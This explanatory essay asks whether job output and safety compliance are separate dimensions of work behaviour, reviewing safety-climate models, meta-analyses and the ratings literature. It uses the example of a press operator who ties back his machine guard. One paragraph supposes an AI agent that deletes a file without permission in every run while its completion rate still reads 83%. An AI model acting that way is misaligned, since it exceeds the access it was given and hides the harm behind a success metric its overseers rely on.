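# Task performance and safety compliance as separate dimensions of work behaviour

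## How job performance is defined and measured

Organisational psychologists define job performance as what people do at work that affects their employer's goals. It includes task performance, meaning the core activities that produce the required output. It also includes other behaviour, such as helping colleagues, turning up and following safety rules. How task performance relates to safety compliance is a practical question for any employer with dangerous machinery, and now also for developers of AI systems that work autonomously.

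Suppose a press operator in a metal shop makes more parts per shift than anyone else on the line, and hardly any of them are scrapped. He also ties back the guard on his press because closing it takes a few seconds every cycle, though he has never had an accident. His supervisor has to give him a single mark out of ten that covers both his output and his safety compliance.

Rotundo and Sackett (2002), in *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings*, studied how managers arrive at an overall performance rating. Managers in five jobs read profiles of invented employees who varied in their task performance, their helpfulness to the organisation and their counterproductive behaviour (voluntary acts that harm it), and gave each employee one overall rating. A separate regression for each manager estimated how much weight they had given each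 of the three. One group of managers gave most weight to task performance, another gave most to counterproductive behaviour, and a third weighted the two heavily and equally. Demographic variables did not account for the differences. On this evidence, a press operator's overall rating depends a good deal on which manager gives it. Rating a written profile is easier than rating someone the manager has worked with for years, so the size of the effect in a real workplace is uncertain, but a single rating still depends on an unstated judgement about how far fast work makes up for tying back machine guards.

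### Behaviour and outcomes

The psychologist John Campbell, whose theory of performance underlies much of the later work on safety, defines performance as action relevant to the organisation's goals. In *Models of Measurement and Their Implications for Research*, Campbell distinguishes performance from its results, which also depend on things outside the person's control. Sonnentag, Volmer and Spychala (2008), in *Job Performance*, give the example of a car seller who presents a model excellently but sells few because there is little demand for that kind of car. Productivity also differs from performance. A firm that measures productivity as units produced per pound of wages can raise every worker's productivity by cutting pay, even if nobody works differently. Campbell accepts outcomes as a measure of an individual's performance only when the individual controls them almost entirely.

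Accidents are a poor measure of how safely someone works. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, point out that accidents have a low base rate and a skewed distribution, with most workers having none in any given period. Chance affects both whether unsafe behaviour leads to an accident and whether the accident causes an injury. A worker who fails to steady a ladder, for example, may fall and be unhurt.

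If injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, so when λ injuries are expected, the probability of exactly *k* is e^(−λ)λ^k / k!. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the standard American injury rate, which counts recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly a hundred people working for a year. A firm whose true rate is one has a 37% chance of recording no injuries over those hours, a 37% chance of recording one and an 18% chance of recording two. A rise from one injury to two is therefore no sign that anything in the firm has changed. Hallowell and colleagues also tried to predict the injury rates of ten construction companies from the companies' own past rates, and concluded that the rate was 96 to 98% random. I would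 not apply that figure to other trades, because it comes from one sector and from a report funded by an industry alliance, but the Poisson calculation requires only that injuries be rare and roughly independent.

The problem is worse for a single worker. At the same rate, someone who works 2,000 hours a year can expect one injury in 100 years. Suppose that tying back the guard multiplies the press operator's risk by ten. He would still have about a 90% chance of getting through a year unharmed and about a 60% chance of getting through five, so a clean record is very weak evidence that he works safely.

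Researchers distinguish safety performance, meaning safety-related behaviour, from safety outcomes such as accidents and injuries. Safety performance takes more work to measure, because firms already keep records of injuries, whereas somebody has to observe behaviour or ask about it.

### Campbell's theory

Campbell divides performance into eight components:

- proficiency in the tasks specific to the job
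- proficiency in tasks common to many jobs
- written and oral communication
- effort
- personal discipline
- support for peers and the team
- supervision and leadership
- management and administration

Not every job has all eight of Campbell's performance components. Rule-breaking, drug use at work and excessive absence all count against personal discipline, so a skilled press operator who breaks rules scores high on job-specific proficiency and low on discipline. Campbell expects the components to correlate, but too weakly to predict a person's score on one from their score on another with much accuracy.

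Components are the things people do. Determinants are the direct causes of differences in how well they do them, and Campbell writes the relation as

PCᵢ = f(DK, PKS, M)

where PCᵢ is performance on component *i*. DK is declarative knowledge: facts, rules, an understanding of what the task requires. PKS is procedural knowledge and skill, the ability to actually do it. M is motivation, which Campbell reduces to three choices: whether to act, how hard to try, and how long to keep trying. He thinks the form of the function unknown and perhaps unknowable, but he does put limits on it. Nothing happens without a choice to act, and nothing happens below some threshold of skill. The determinants therefore cannot simply add up, and no amount of dexterity compensates for a decision to leave the guard open.

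*A Confirmatory Test of a Model of Performance Determinants* (McCloy, Campbell and Cudeck, 1994) specifies "3, and only 3" determinants of performance: what people know, what they can do and what they choose to do. Ability, personality, training and experience affect performance only indirectly, by changing one or more of these three. Later researchers also treat safety climate, which is how workers see their employer's attitude to safety, as an indirect influence. The theory holds working conditions constant, so a machine guard that jams would count as part of the situation rather than a fact about the operator.

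Under this scheme, a press operator accused of carelessness may not know the rule, may never have learned to work quickly with the guard closed, or may have the knowledge and skill but choose not to comply. Neal and Griffin (2002) conclude in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour* that training suits a lack of knowledge or skill, but that when motivation is lacking, managers should look at leadership, climate, the design of the work and the individual's own attitudes.

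It also matters which determinants of performance a measure reflects. Campbell describes a study of supermarket checkout staff in which researchers compared scores on a standardised test of the job with computer records of the same people's everyday work. Both measures were highly reliable, but the correlation between them was surprisingly low. The researchers' explanation was that everybody tries hard in a test, so the test measures what people can do, while the records measure what they normally do. Safety inspections have the same weakness as the test. If an operator unties his machine guard when the inspector walks in, the inspection shows that he knows how to comply, but not whether he usually does.

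### Task and contextual performance

A coarser division, between task performance and contextual performance, has been at least as influential. Borman and Motowidlo (1993) proposed it in *Expanding the Criterion Domain to Include Elements of Contextual Performance*. Task performance contributes to what they call the technical core, the process that turns materials into the firm's product. Contextual performance supports the social and psychological setting in which that process runs. They listed five kinds of contextual performance: volunteering for extra work, persisting with enthusiasm, helping others, following rules and procedures even when it is inconvenient, and openly defending the organisation's objectives.

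Sonnentag and colleagues summarise three differences that the literature draws between task and contextual performance. Task performance is specific to the job, depends mainly on ability, and is part of the formal job. Contextual performance is much the same across jobs, depends mainly on motivation and personality, and is discretionary. Borman and Motowidlo (1997) provide some support for the claim about personality in *Task Performance and Contextual Performance*, reporting that scores on one personality inventory correlate more highly with contextual measures than with overall performance.

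Discretion is a less reliable basis for separating contextual from task performance. Rotundo and Sackett object that the same behaviour may be required in one firm and optional in another. The problem is especially clear with rule-following, which Borman and Motowidlo list under contextual performance, because few employers regard their safety rules as optional.

Motowidlo, Borman and Schmit (1997), in *A Theory of Individual Differences in Task and Contextual Performance*, define performance as the total value to the organisation of all the separate things a person does over a standard period. On that definition, each cycle of the press with its guard tied back contributes a part and a small risk. The two can be combined into a single total, but only after someone decides how much the risk counts, and Rotundo and Sackett's managers disagreed about that.

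### Safety compliance, participation and climate

Neal and Griffin treat safety as its own domain of job performance and apply the distinction between task and contextual performance to it. Safety compliance is carrying out the core activities that keep a workplace safe, such as following standard procedures, wearing protective equipment and closing a machine's guard. Safety participation is largely voluntary behaviour, such as showing a new colleague how to clear a jam or going to a safety meeting, that may do little for the worker's own safety but helps make the workplace safer for others.

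Four schemes classify closing the guard differently, and none places it under technical proficiency. Campbell treats it as personal discipline, Borman and Motowidlo as contextual performance, and Neal and Griffin as the safety counterpart of task performance. Kevin Murphy's 1989 taxonomy, which Rotundo and Sackett review, lists safety violations among "destructive or hazardous behaviors".

Safety climate is how workers perceive the policies, procedures and practices that affect safety, and how much they think the organisation values it. If an order is running late and the foreman ignores a machine guard that has been tied back, workers take it as a sign that management puts the order before safety, even if a poster on the wall says otherwise. Climate is a possible cause of behaviour, and Neal and Griffin criticise questionnaires that mix the two by measuring climate with questions about whether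 respondents take part in safety activities.

An error is an unintended failure, such as forgetting to close the guard. The press operator instead commits a violation, which is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intent to cause harm.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, usually with software tools that let it open files, run code or send messages. A reward is a numerical score that developers attach to an agent's behaviour in training, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The completion rate is the share of an agent's runs in which it finishes the assigned task. An agent that finishes its task in 83 of 100 runs has a completion rate of 83%, even if it deleted a file without permission in every run.

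### Correlations and factors

Most of the evidence on how these behaviours relate consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures rise and fall together across people. A value of zero means there is no linear relation. The square of *r* is the share of variance the two measures have in common. Christian and colleagues pooled five studies with 2,909 participants and found an average correlation of .32 between safety compliance and safety participation, so the two share about a tenth of their variance.

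The reported correlation between safety compliance and safety participation, corrected for random measurement error, is .46. Random error in questionnaires tends to make the observed correlation too low. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Using the average reliabilities, .73 for compliance and .79 for participation, gives about .42. The reported figure is higher because it comes from correcting each study separately. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from .26 to .66.

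The correction formula deals only with random error. McCloy and colleagues divide the variance in any observed score into true variance, random error, and contamination, which is consistent but irrelevant. A supervisor who likes a worker and rates him higher on everything (psychologists call this halo) contaminates all of that worker's ratings in the same direction. If halo has already inflated a correlation, the correction inflates it further.

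Factor analysis uses the correlations among many items to test whether a smaller number of underlying dimensions, or factors, could account for them. In a study that Neal and Griffin describe, questions about management values, safety communication, practices, training and equipment formed five factors. These reflected one broader factor, which the researchers took to be the value that the organisation places on safety. The analysis therefore supports treating safety climate as either one dimension or five, depending on whether one looks at the broader factor or the five beneath it.

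Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, note that the supposedly distinct dimensions of job performance all correlate positively, which suggests a general factor, and that the halo effect in ratings does not fully explain it. Citing a later meta-analysis, Sonnentag and colleagues accept that a composite score can be justified if it makes theoretical sense. Campbell thinks that reducing his eight components any further would hide too much. A general factor can exist alongside useful separate dimensions, so the disagreement is partly about what the score is for.

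### Three claims that need different evidence

When writers call two kinds of behaviour "separate dimensions", they may mean that they can be told apart, that they correlate weakly, or that they have different causes. None of these claims implies either of the others. For example, height and arm span are easy to tell apart, but they correlate strongly.

A weak correlation between two behaviours does not establish that they have different causes. Experience might make press operators both faster and more careful, while a bonus per part makes them faster and less careful. These influences can cancel out, leaving speed and care almost uncorrelated even though they share both causes. Behaviours with different causes can also be correlated. Suppose one firm hires for manual skill and inspects its machine guards daily, and another does neither. If their workers are pooled, speed will rise with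 compliance, even though the difference in speed comes from skill and the difference in compliance comes from inspection.

Factor analysis helps test whether two kinds of work behaviour are distinct, and a correlation shows how closely they are related. Testing whether they have different causes requires a study that measures the suspected causes or, better, changes them. These tests can point in different directions. Safety compliance and safety participation, for example, are distinguishable and only moderately correlated, yet Christian and colleagues found that safety knowledge was related almost equally to both, with corrected correlations of .60 and .61.

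## The view that safety is a separate kind of job performance

Some organisational psychologists treat safe behaviour as a separate domain of job performance, with its own causes and measures. On this view, a supervisor can learn little about whether a press operator works safely from the operator's output or general rating, and has to look at what he does about safety. If the operator has tied back the guard on his press, the reason should lie in what he knows about safety, how much he cares about it and how the firm treats it.

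*Perceptions of Safety at Work* (Griffin and Neal, 2000) proposed the best-known version of this view. *Validating a Safety Climate Model in Metal Processing Industries* (Braunger, Frank and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of safety research and found more than 90 references to Griffin and Neal's model or its framework.

### Reasons for a separate domain

Neal and Griffin's 2002 overview describes safety as a specific domain of performance, like customer service. A shop assistant's courtesy is part of her job performance, but someone trying to explain it would look at how the shop trains staff to handle complaints, and would learn little from how fast she stacks shelves.

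Burke, Sarpy, Tesluk and Smith-Crowe proposed a different model in 2002, but also treated safety as a kind of performance that deserves its own measures. Their definition covers whatever people in nearly any job do to keep themselves, their colleagues, customers and outsiders safe and well, and to protect the environment. A press operator and a laboratory technician share few core tasks, but both wear protective equipment and can report hazards. According to Griffin and Curcuruto's *Safety Climate in Organizations* (2016), Burke and his colleagues also made the point that researchers can measure safety behaviours by how often people carry them out, and can distinguish them by their causes and by how they vary with accidents and injuries.

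Griffin and Curcuruto cite a meta-analysis of 32 samples of working adults in which people who behaved more safely had fewer injuries, with a correlation of −.21. The correlation is modest, but chance has so much influence on injuries that even an excellent measure of behaviour would not correlate strongly with them. The correlation alone does not justify treating safety as a separate domain, because good workers in general may have fewer injuries.

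### How the model works

Griffin and Neal applied Campbell's distinction between the components and determinants of performance to safety. The components are safety compliance and safety participation, and the determinants are knowledge, skill and motivation specific to safety. Safety climate is an antecedent, which means it affects behaviour only by changing the determinants. Neal and Griffin expect other antecedents to matter, including supportive leadership and the worker's conscientiousness.

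Climate can affect knowledge, because where managers take safety seriously, workers are more likely to get useful training and to hear about hazards from one another. It can also affect motivation, though less obviously. Griffin and Curcuruto explain why people often don't protect themselves, even though they are the ones at risk. Tying back the guard saves the operator a few seconds every cycle, while an injury is unlikely and may be years away, so the shortcut can seem worth it. In a good safety climate, he expects a quick and fairly certain benefit from keeping the guard closed, such as his supervisor's approval, and this can outweigh the seconds he loses.

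Neal and Griffin follow Campbell on the determinants of performance: a worker needs knowledge, skill and motivation for both safety compliance and safety participation. An operator cannot teach a new colleague to clear a jam safely without knowing how, and may not bother even then.

The model makes two predictions that a survey can test. The first is full mediation, which means that climate should affect behaviour only through the determinants. Once researchers account for a worker's safety knowledge, skill and motivation, his view of the climate should not help them predict his behaviour. The second is that knowledge should matter more for compliance, and motivation more for participation. This follows from the analogy with task and contextual performance. Compliance, like task performance, requires people to know how to do something, whereas participation is largely voluntary and so depends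 on their wanting to do it.

### The first tests

Griffin and Neal tested their model in two questionnaire studies of Australian manufacturing and mining employees. The answers supported treating compliance and participation as separate components. Workers' ratings of their own safety knowledge and motivation predicted how safely they said they behaved, and mediated the link between safety climate and behaviour. Griffin and Neal also measured motivation to comply and motivation to participate separately. According to Braunger and colleagues, the two motivations correlated at .75 but had different effects on behaviour. Later studies went back to a single measure of motivation.

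Neal, Griffin and Hart (2000), in *The impact of organisational climate on safety climate and individual behaviour*, surveyed 525 employees and added general organisational climate, or how workers see their workplace as a whole. Neal and Griffin report that safety climate mediated the relation between general climate and safety behaviour. They take this to mean that workers judge their firm's attitude to safety in light of how it treats them in general.

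The prediction about motivation did worse. Toderi, Gaggia and colleagues (2015) report in *Griffin and Neal's Safety Model* that motivation in the 525-employee study was related more strongly to compliance (.57) than to participation (.29), the opposite of what was predicted. The paper labels these figures R², the share of variance explained, but it gives the same label to two numbers from the Austrian study that are path coefficients in that study's own table. The .57 and .29 are therefore probably path coefficients too, though compliance has the stronger relation under either reading.

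All of these results come from workers' ratings of themselves. Toderi and colleagues reprint the 16 statements that Neal, Griffin and Hart used, four for each scale, which workers rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One knowledge statement is "I know how to perform my job in a safe manner", and one compliance statement is "I carry out my work in a safe manner". A worker who agrees with one will find it awkward to disagree with the other, so some of the correlation between knowledge and compliance may come from the wording.

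### Replications in Austria and Italy

Braunger and colleagues tested the model in 22 medium-sized metal-processing firms in Austria. They invited 3,906 employees to fill in a questionnaire, and 2,332 did so. They then excluded people who did not work in production, people who had neither safety training nor any need for protective equipment, and anyone with missing answers, which left 1,075. They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, a method that estimates the relations between the factors underlying the answers all at once. It produces path coefficients, each of which is the expected change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the other causes in the model stay the same.

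Safety climate predicted both knowledge (.44) and motivation (.54). To find how much of climate's relation with compliance runs through the determinants, one multiplies the coefficients along each route and adds the results:

0.44 × 0.22 + 0.54 × 0.71 ≈ 0.48

About four fifths of that comes through motivation. The same calculation for participation gives .25.

Knowledge and motivation only partly mediated the relation between climate and behaviour. A model that also allowed direct paths from climate to behaviour fitted the answers significantly better, with coefficients of .19 for compliance and .30 for participation. More than half of climate's relation with participation bypassed knowledge and motivation. This is awkward for a model built on Campbell's theory, which allows only three direct determinants of performance. However, the questionnaire did not measure skill, and its few questions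 about motivation may have missed much of what motivates people. Braunger and colleagues also mention social exchange, the idea that workers whose employer looks after their safety reciprocate by doing more for safety themselves. Campbell would presumably count that as motivation, in which case the direct path may only show that the survey measured motivation badly.

Toderi and colleagues surveyed 277 Italian construction and logistics workers who were about to start a compulsory safety course. Their results compare with the Austrian ones as follows.

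| Path | Braunger and colleagues, Austria | Toderi and colleagues, Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to compliance | .22 | .33 |
| Knowledge to participation | .11 | .39 |
| Motivation to compliance | .71 | .42 |
| Motivation to participation | .38 | .29 |

In Austria, knowledge mattered more for compliance than for participation, as the model predicts, but in Italy it mattered slightly more for participation. The model also predicts that motivation matters more for participation, but in both countries it mattered more for compliance, as it had in the 525-employee study. Toderi and colleagues also describe a Korean study by Kwon and Kim, which did find motivation more closely related to participation, and which found no significant relation between knowledge and participation.

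I would not draw much from the Italian result for knowledge, because the gap between .33 and .39 is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Toderi and colleagues also set up their path model so that knowledge and motivation could not correlate, although the scores for the two correlated at .49. An ordinary regression calculated from their published correlations allows for this overlap, and it gives knowledge almost the same weight in predicting compliance (.30) as participation (.29). Motivation still has more weight for compliance (.30) than for participation (.21).

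Toderi and colleagues suggest a reason why the predictions about motivation keep failing. The statements used to measure motivation are about whether safety is important in general, and none is about whether it is worth giving up time for a safety meeting. Nearly everybody agrees that safety is important, and the Italian workers averaged 4.47 out of 5. When most people score close to the maximum, their scores are little help in predicting who will volunteer. Griffin and Neal's original split between two kinds of motivation might have allowed a fairer test, so it seems a pity that later researchers dropped it.

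The low Austrian figures for knowledge also need to be read with care, because knowledge varied less between workers than anything else the survey measured. A cause that hardly varies cannot explain much of the variation in behaviour. In a factory where everyone has had the same training, knowledge will look unimportant even if nobody could work safely without it.

The evidence that compliance and participation are distinct has held up better. In the Italian study, a model with four separate factors (knowledge, motivation, compliance and participation) fitted the answers much better than models with one or two. But the two-factor model merged knowledge with motivation as well as compliance with participation, so its poor fit does not show which merger caused the problem. Toderi and colleagues also checked whether the statements within each scale were more closely related to each other than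 the scale was to the other scales. Participation passed, scoring .64 for the relation among its statements against a correlation of .48. Correcting the correlation for unreliability raises it to about .61, so participation passes only narrowly.

In the Austrian survey, scores for compliance and participation correlated at .37. Braunger and colleagues found no significant association between them once their model accounted for climate, knowledge and motivation. If that is right, the two behaviours correlate because they share causes, though the causes matter to different degrees. However, the compliance scale had a reliability of only .57, which makes an association easier to miss.

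Neither survey can show which way causation runs, because workers were questioned only once. Following the rules may make them care more about safety, rather than the reverse. The Austrian survey also used each worker's own view of the climate, whereas Griffin and Curcuruto reserve the term safety climate for perceptions that a group shares, partly to distinguish it from personal attitudes. A cheerful worker may rate his managers, his knowledge and his behaviour highly. Neal and Griffin describe longitudinal research in which conscientiousness predicted later motivation, compliance and participation, and how safely a work group behaved predicted its later accidents. Those findings are harder to explain by a passing mood, although they do not test every link in the model.

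### Burke's four factors and safety citizenship

Burke and his colleagues divide safety performance into four factors:

- using personal protective equipment
- following work practices that reduce risk
- communicating about hazards and accidents
- exercising employees' rights and responsibilities

These factors group behaviours by what people do, whereas Griffin and Neal group them mainly by whether the job requires them. If a firm requires workers to report accidents but makes reporting a loose cable voluntary, Burke's scheme puts both reports under communication, while Griffin and Neal's separates them. Burke's scheme also separates behaviours that Griffin and Neal combine. If the press operator always wears his gloves but ties back his guard, he scores well on equipment and badly on work practices, while a single compliance score averages the two and hides the problem.

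Griffin helped to devise the division into compliance and participation. Griffin and Curcuruto call it more refined than Burke's, even though it has fewer categories. Its advantage is that it comes with a theory of causes. A supervisor deciding what to check on the shop floor would probably find Burke's list more useful.

Other researchers have broken up participation. They often call it safety citizenship, by analogy with organisational citizenship, which is helpful behaviour beyond the formal job. The varieties that Griffin and Curcuruto list include:

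- helping colleagues with safety
- stewardship, or looking out for others' safety
- civic virtue, such as keeping informed about safety issues
- whistleblowing
- initiating changes to make work safer
- voice, meaning raising concerns and suggesting improvements

They credit the list to several papers, including Hofmann, Morgeson and Gerras (2003), which they cite for civic virtue and initiating change.

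Griffin and Curcuruto divide much of this behaviour into affiliative citizenship, such as helping, and proactive citizenship, which tries to change how things are done. An operator who shows a new colleague how to clear a jam is being affiliative. If he tells the foreman that the press jams because the firm buys cheap steel, he is being proactive and taking more of a risk. In research that Griffin and Curcuruto cite, affiliative citizenship was associated with minor incidents such as property damage and very small injuries. Proactive citizenship was associated with fewer injuries serious enough to cause time off work, and with more reports of near misses, which are events that could have hurt someone but did not. A rise in near-miss reports can therefore be a good sign. If a manager treats each report as a failure, workers may report fewer near misses even though no fewer occur.

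If helping and speaking up relate to different outcomes, participation may also be too broad a category. The argument for separating compliance from participation could be used to divide each of them further, and the research gives no obvious point at which to stop. How finely to divide safety behaviour depends on the purpose of the measure, as it does with Campbell's eight components.

### No measure of ordinary output

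Neal and Griffin's 2002 diagram of the model contains safety climate, safety knowledge and skill, safety motivation, safety compliance and safety participation. It leaves out how many parts the press operator makes and how many are scrapped, and none of the 16 statements covers either. Neither the Austrian nor the Italian survey measured output, so their results concern how two kinds of safety behaviour relate to each other and cannot show that either differs from task performance.

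Evidence that safety compliance differs from safety participation does not show that compliance differs from output. This is easy to miss because the model borrows so much from research on task performance. Braunger and colleagues even write "task performance" in brackets after safety compliance. But compliance is the counterpart of task performance only within the domain of safety. Closing a machine guard, for example, is a core activity for keeping the workplace safe, but it produces no parts.

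A direct test would measure the same workers' output, technical skill, safety knowledge, safety motivation and compliance. If safety is a separate domain, safety knowledge and motivation should predict compliance better than technical skill does, and technical skill should better predict output. Ideally, inspectors would observe compliance and output would come from production records, because workers who think highly of themselves may claim to be both fast and careful. The view would be weakened most if technical skill predicted output and compliance equally well.

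Neal and Griffin leave the question open. They describe a related project to map the behaviours that make up effective performance, including safety, and regard combining the two as future work. Their comparison with customer service is a reasonable argument for studying safety separately, but they did not test it against ordinary output.

### The warning about incentives

Neal and Griffin observe that many safety programmes are based on the assumption that people break rules because they have the wrong attitude, and so use feedback and incentives to change behaviour. They warn that a programme aimed only at compliance may weaken participation by reducing either its valence (how much someone values a result) or its instrumentality (how far they believe an action will bring that result about).

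Suppose the metal shop starts paying a weekly bonus to every operator whose guard is closed at each spot check. The press operator unties his guard. He used to spend ten minutes now and then helping a new colleague, and the foreman thanked him for it. The foreman is now busy with spot checks and no longer notices, so helping has less instrumentality: it does less to earn his approval. The operator may also come to see safety as something the firm pays for by the item, which would make unpaid help seem less worthwhile. The firm's records would show the rise in compliance, but nobody would notice the drop in helping unless it was counted.

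Neal and Griffin derive this warning from their model and report no study of such a scheme. The correlation of .75 between the two kinds of motivation means that people who are keen to comply are usually keen to participate too. This does not contradict the warning, because the correlation compares different people at one time and does not show how one person's willingness to help changes when the firm starts paying for something else. To find out, a firm could introduce the bonus for some crews and not others, and record hazard reports and help given to colleagues as well as closed guards.

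## The view that safe work is simply good work

Other writers see no need to treat safety as a separate domain. In their view, an operator who ties back the guard on his press is bad at his job no matter how many parts he makes, because the job is to make parts without hurting anyone.

The view that safe work is simply good work is more useful as a prediction than as a definition of competence. The prediction is that one underlying quality, such as conscientiousness in a worker or good organisation in a factory, raises both output and safety, so a measure of one should be a guide to the other. If the view is a definition, no evidence can count against it. A supervisor can agree that every competent operator closes the guard and still not know whether his fastest operator does.

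### The efficient factory and the safe factory

The American Engineering Council (1928), in *Safety and Production*, asked whether the safe factory is the efficient factory. Albert Whitney, who wrote the report's statement of the problem, compared an accident to a headache, a sign that something is wrong elsewhere. He had in mind the safety of an express train with a sound engine and a well-kept track, which is fast and safe for the same reasons, rather than the safety of a factory where very little happens. He knew that accidents also reduce output directly, and put the insured costs at no more than a quarter of the whole loss. But he thought the more important link was indirect, in that safety and efficiency both result from how well managers organise the work, and he expected morale to improve with them.

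The Council's committee could not measure efficiency across such different factories, so it used output per hour worked. It sorted industries by whether output and accident rates had risen or fallen over several years, then counted the employees in each group. The top left figure below is calculated from a ratio the committee published.

| | Accident rates fell | Accident rates rose |
|---|---|---|
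| Output per hour rose | about 845,000 | 72,200 |
| Output per hour fell | 7,754 | 7,377 |

The committee calculated a correlation of .835 from these figures and said that a "safe" factory was eleven times more likely to be "productive" than an unsafe one. Both numbers are misleading, because output was rising almost everywhere, whatever happened to accidents. The ratio of employees working where output was rising to those working where it was falling was 109 to 1 in the safe industries and about 10 to 1 in the unsafe ones. The first ratio is eleven times the second, but the percentages of employees working where output was rising were 99% and 91%.

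The coefficient of .835 matches a measure called Yule's Q. If *a* and *b* are the top row of the table and *c* and *d* the bottom row, then

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Q can be close to 1 even when one variable is little help in predicting the other. An ordinary correlation coefficient for the same table is about .18.

The result also depends on how the committee classified a few industries. It left out industries with 85,638 employees because their accidents had become more frequent but less severe, or the reverse. Yet it counted another group, with about 332,000 employees, as safe even though its accidents had also become more frequent and less severe, because accident frequency had risen by less than output. Q would fall to about .74 if that group were also left out, and to about .09 if it were counted as unsafe.

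The committee also looked at 330 individual plants and picked out 81 with a high level of attainment. A plant qualified for this group only if at least 60% of its year-to-year changes combined rising output with falling accident frequency, so comparing the group's figure of 60.9% with the 47.3% for all 330 plants is circular.

The committee acknowledged that a factory can increase output by sacrificing safety. In forging, output per hour and accident frequency both rose by about 20%. The committee still concluded that safe factories are generally the efficient ones. It credited good management, because nearly all the firms in its most successful group were nationally known and had a reputation for being progressive. But it did not measure management separately, and a firm may gain a progressive reputation because its output is rising.

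Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company engineer, became one of the best-known writers on industrial accidents. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he reviewed 75,000 injury and illness cases, 63,000 of them from plant managers, and argued that accidents follow a sequence in which a fault of the person comes before the unsafe act. If that fault is carelessness, it would presumably lead to spoiled parts as well as injuries. According to TU Delft's history of safety science, Heinrich had a practical framework for safe and efficient production by 1950. Later writers have questioned his data and conclusions.

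### The general factor in performance ratings

The modern argument that good workers are safe workers relies on performance ratings. Viswesvaran and Ones report positive correlations between dimensions of job performance, based on more than 300 studies. The project that compiled these studies collected 486 measures of job performance from published articles and sorted them into ten dimensions, including productivity, quality, effort and compliance with rules. In *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) analysed 90 years of such studies. After allowing for halo and three other sources of measurement error, they estimated that a general factor accounted for 60% of the variance in ratings.

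Suppose the general factor accounts for 60% of the variance in both output and rule compliance, and the two have nothing else in common. Output and compliance would then correlate at .60. If both are also normally distributed, about one in ten of the operators in the top tenth for output would still be worse than average at following rules. A supervisor could reasonably expect the best producers to be more compliant than most, but would still have to check their machine guards.

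Viswesvaran and Ones think the most likely common causes are cognitive ability and conscientiousness. A conscientious operator spends more of the shift working and pays more attention to detail, so he learns more about his press. The same attention might make him more careful with the guard.

Critics reply that the general factor in ratings is partly halo. Viswesvaran and colleagues estimate that halo inflates the correlations between dimensions by 33% in supervisors' ratings and 63% in colleagues' ratings. A true correlation of .45 would therefore appear as about .60 and .73, respectively. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found that the amount of halo was unrelated to how strongly the dimensions really correlated. Raters may therefore see a good all-round worker even in a job where speed and care are only weakly related.

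Researchers can reduce halo by taking the output rating from one supervisor and the compliance rating from another. This removes the effect of an impression that only one of them holds, but not the effect of a shared reputation. If everyone in the shop knows the press operator as the best on the line, both supervisors may inflate his ratings.

The apparent strength of the link between two kinds of performance also depends heavily on how reliable the ratings are assumed to be when the correlation is corrected. Shen (2014) discusses a widely used estimate, based on data on 14,650 people, that two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate at only .52. Some researchers consider this estimate too low. If the ratings of both kinds of performance have a reliability of .52, an observed correlation of .31 becomes .60 after correction. With a reliability of .80, it becomes .39.

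None of the ten dimensions is specifically about safety. The closest, compliance with rules, covers a worker's acceptance of authority in general. An operator whose foreman wants the order finished may tie back the guard on his machine because he does what the foreman wants, and the foreman may then rate him highly for compliance.

### Management practices that serve both ends

Whitney's idea that good organisation produces both safety and efficiency has a modern counterpart in research on personnel management. In 1999 Barling and Zacharatos argued that managing safety is no different from managing any other behaviour, so practices that improve general performance should also improve safety. *Designing a Safer Workplace* (Parker, Axtell and Turner, 2001) lists ten practices that Barling and Zacharatos proposed, including selective hiring, extensive training, job security and letting teams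 manage themselves.

Parker and colleagues tested part of this argument by following 161 frontline employees of one manufacturer for 18 months. Employees with more autonomy and better communication at work reported following safety procedures more closely, even when earlier levels of these variables were controlled for. Supportive supervision predicted safer working 18 months later. Commitment to the organisation mediated the effect of autonomy. Such commitment could plausibly improve other work too, but the study examined effects on safe working, not output.

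Zacharatos, Barling and Iverson took up the argument in 2005. They found that employees who saw more of these management practices around them were more safety-minded and had fewer injuries, as Turner, Barling and colleagues (2021) report in *Human resource management practices and organizational injury rates*. Trust in management and perceptions of safety climate helped to explain the link.

Turner and colleagues asked which practices mattered and whether the same pattern held for whole firms. Researchers visited 58 single-site British manufacturers. At each firm they interviewed managers for about three hours, talked to workers on the shop floor and read documents such as training schedules. They then scored each firm on selection, training, appraisal, pay relative to other firms, and empowerment, meaning how far operators dealt with problems such as quality issues and minor repairs themselves.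 The national safety regulator supplied injury records for 49 of the firms, which had 252 injuries between them over the following two years.

Only empowerment predicted fewer injuries. Firms that scored one point higher on the four-point empowerment scale had a 54% lower injury rate, after allowing for firm size, the industry's injury rate and the other four practices. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 69%. This is stronger evidence than a survey in which workers describe both their managers and their own behaviour, because the injury records came later and from a different source. It does not establish that empowerment prevents injuries, since managers may give more freedom to workers who are already careful, and a climate of trust could produce both.

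Turner and colleagues found no significant effect for the other four practices, and warn that 49 firms may be too few to detect one. But in their table of results, the coefficients for selection and pay are both positive and more than twice their standard errors, which would normally make them statistically significant. Unless the table contains a mistake, a firm one point higher on careful selection, or on pay, had about 70% more injuries, even though many people would call both practices good management.

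The scores also give little support to the idea that good management is a single quality. Firms that trained their workers extensively also tended to select and appraise them carefully (both correlations were .58). But empowerment, the practice that predicted fewer injuries, correlated at only .16 with training and .08 with selection.

Turner and colleagues did not analyse output in this study. They cite separate research in which empowerment was also the practice most strongly associated with productivity, and conclude that safety and economic performance can go together. This is reasonable evidence that a firm can choose a practice that helps with both, but weaker evidence that productive firms are safe, since a firm can also raise productivity with better machines or tighter deadlines.

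### Unsafe acts as counterproductive behaviour

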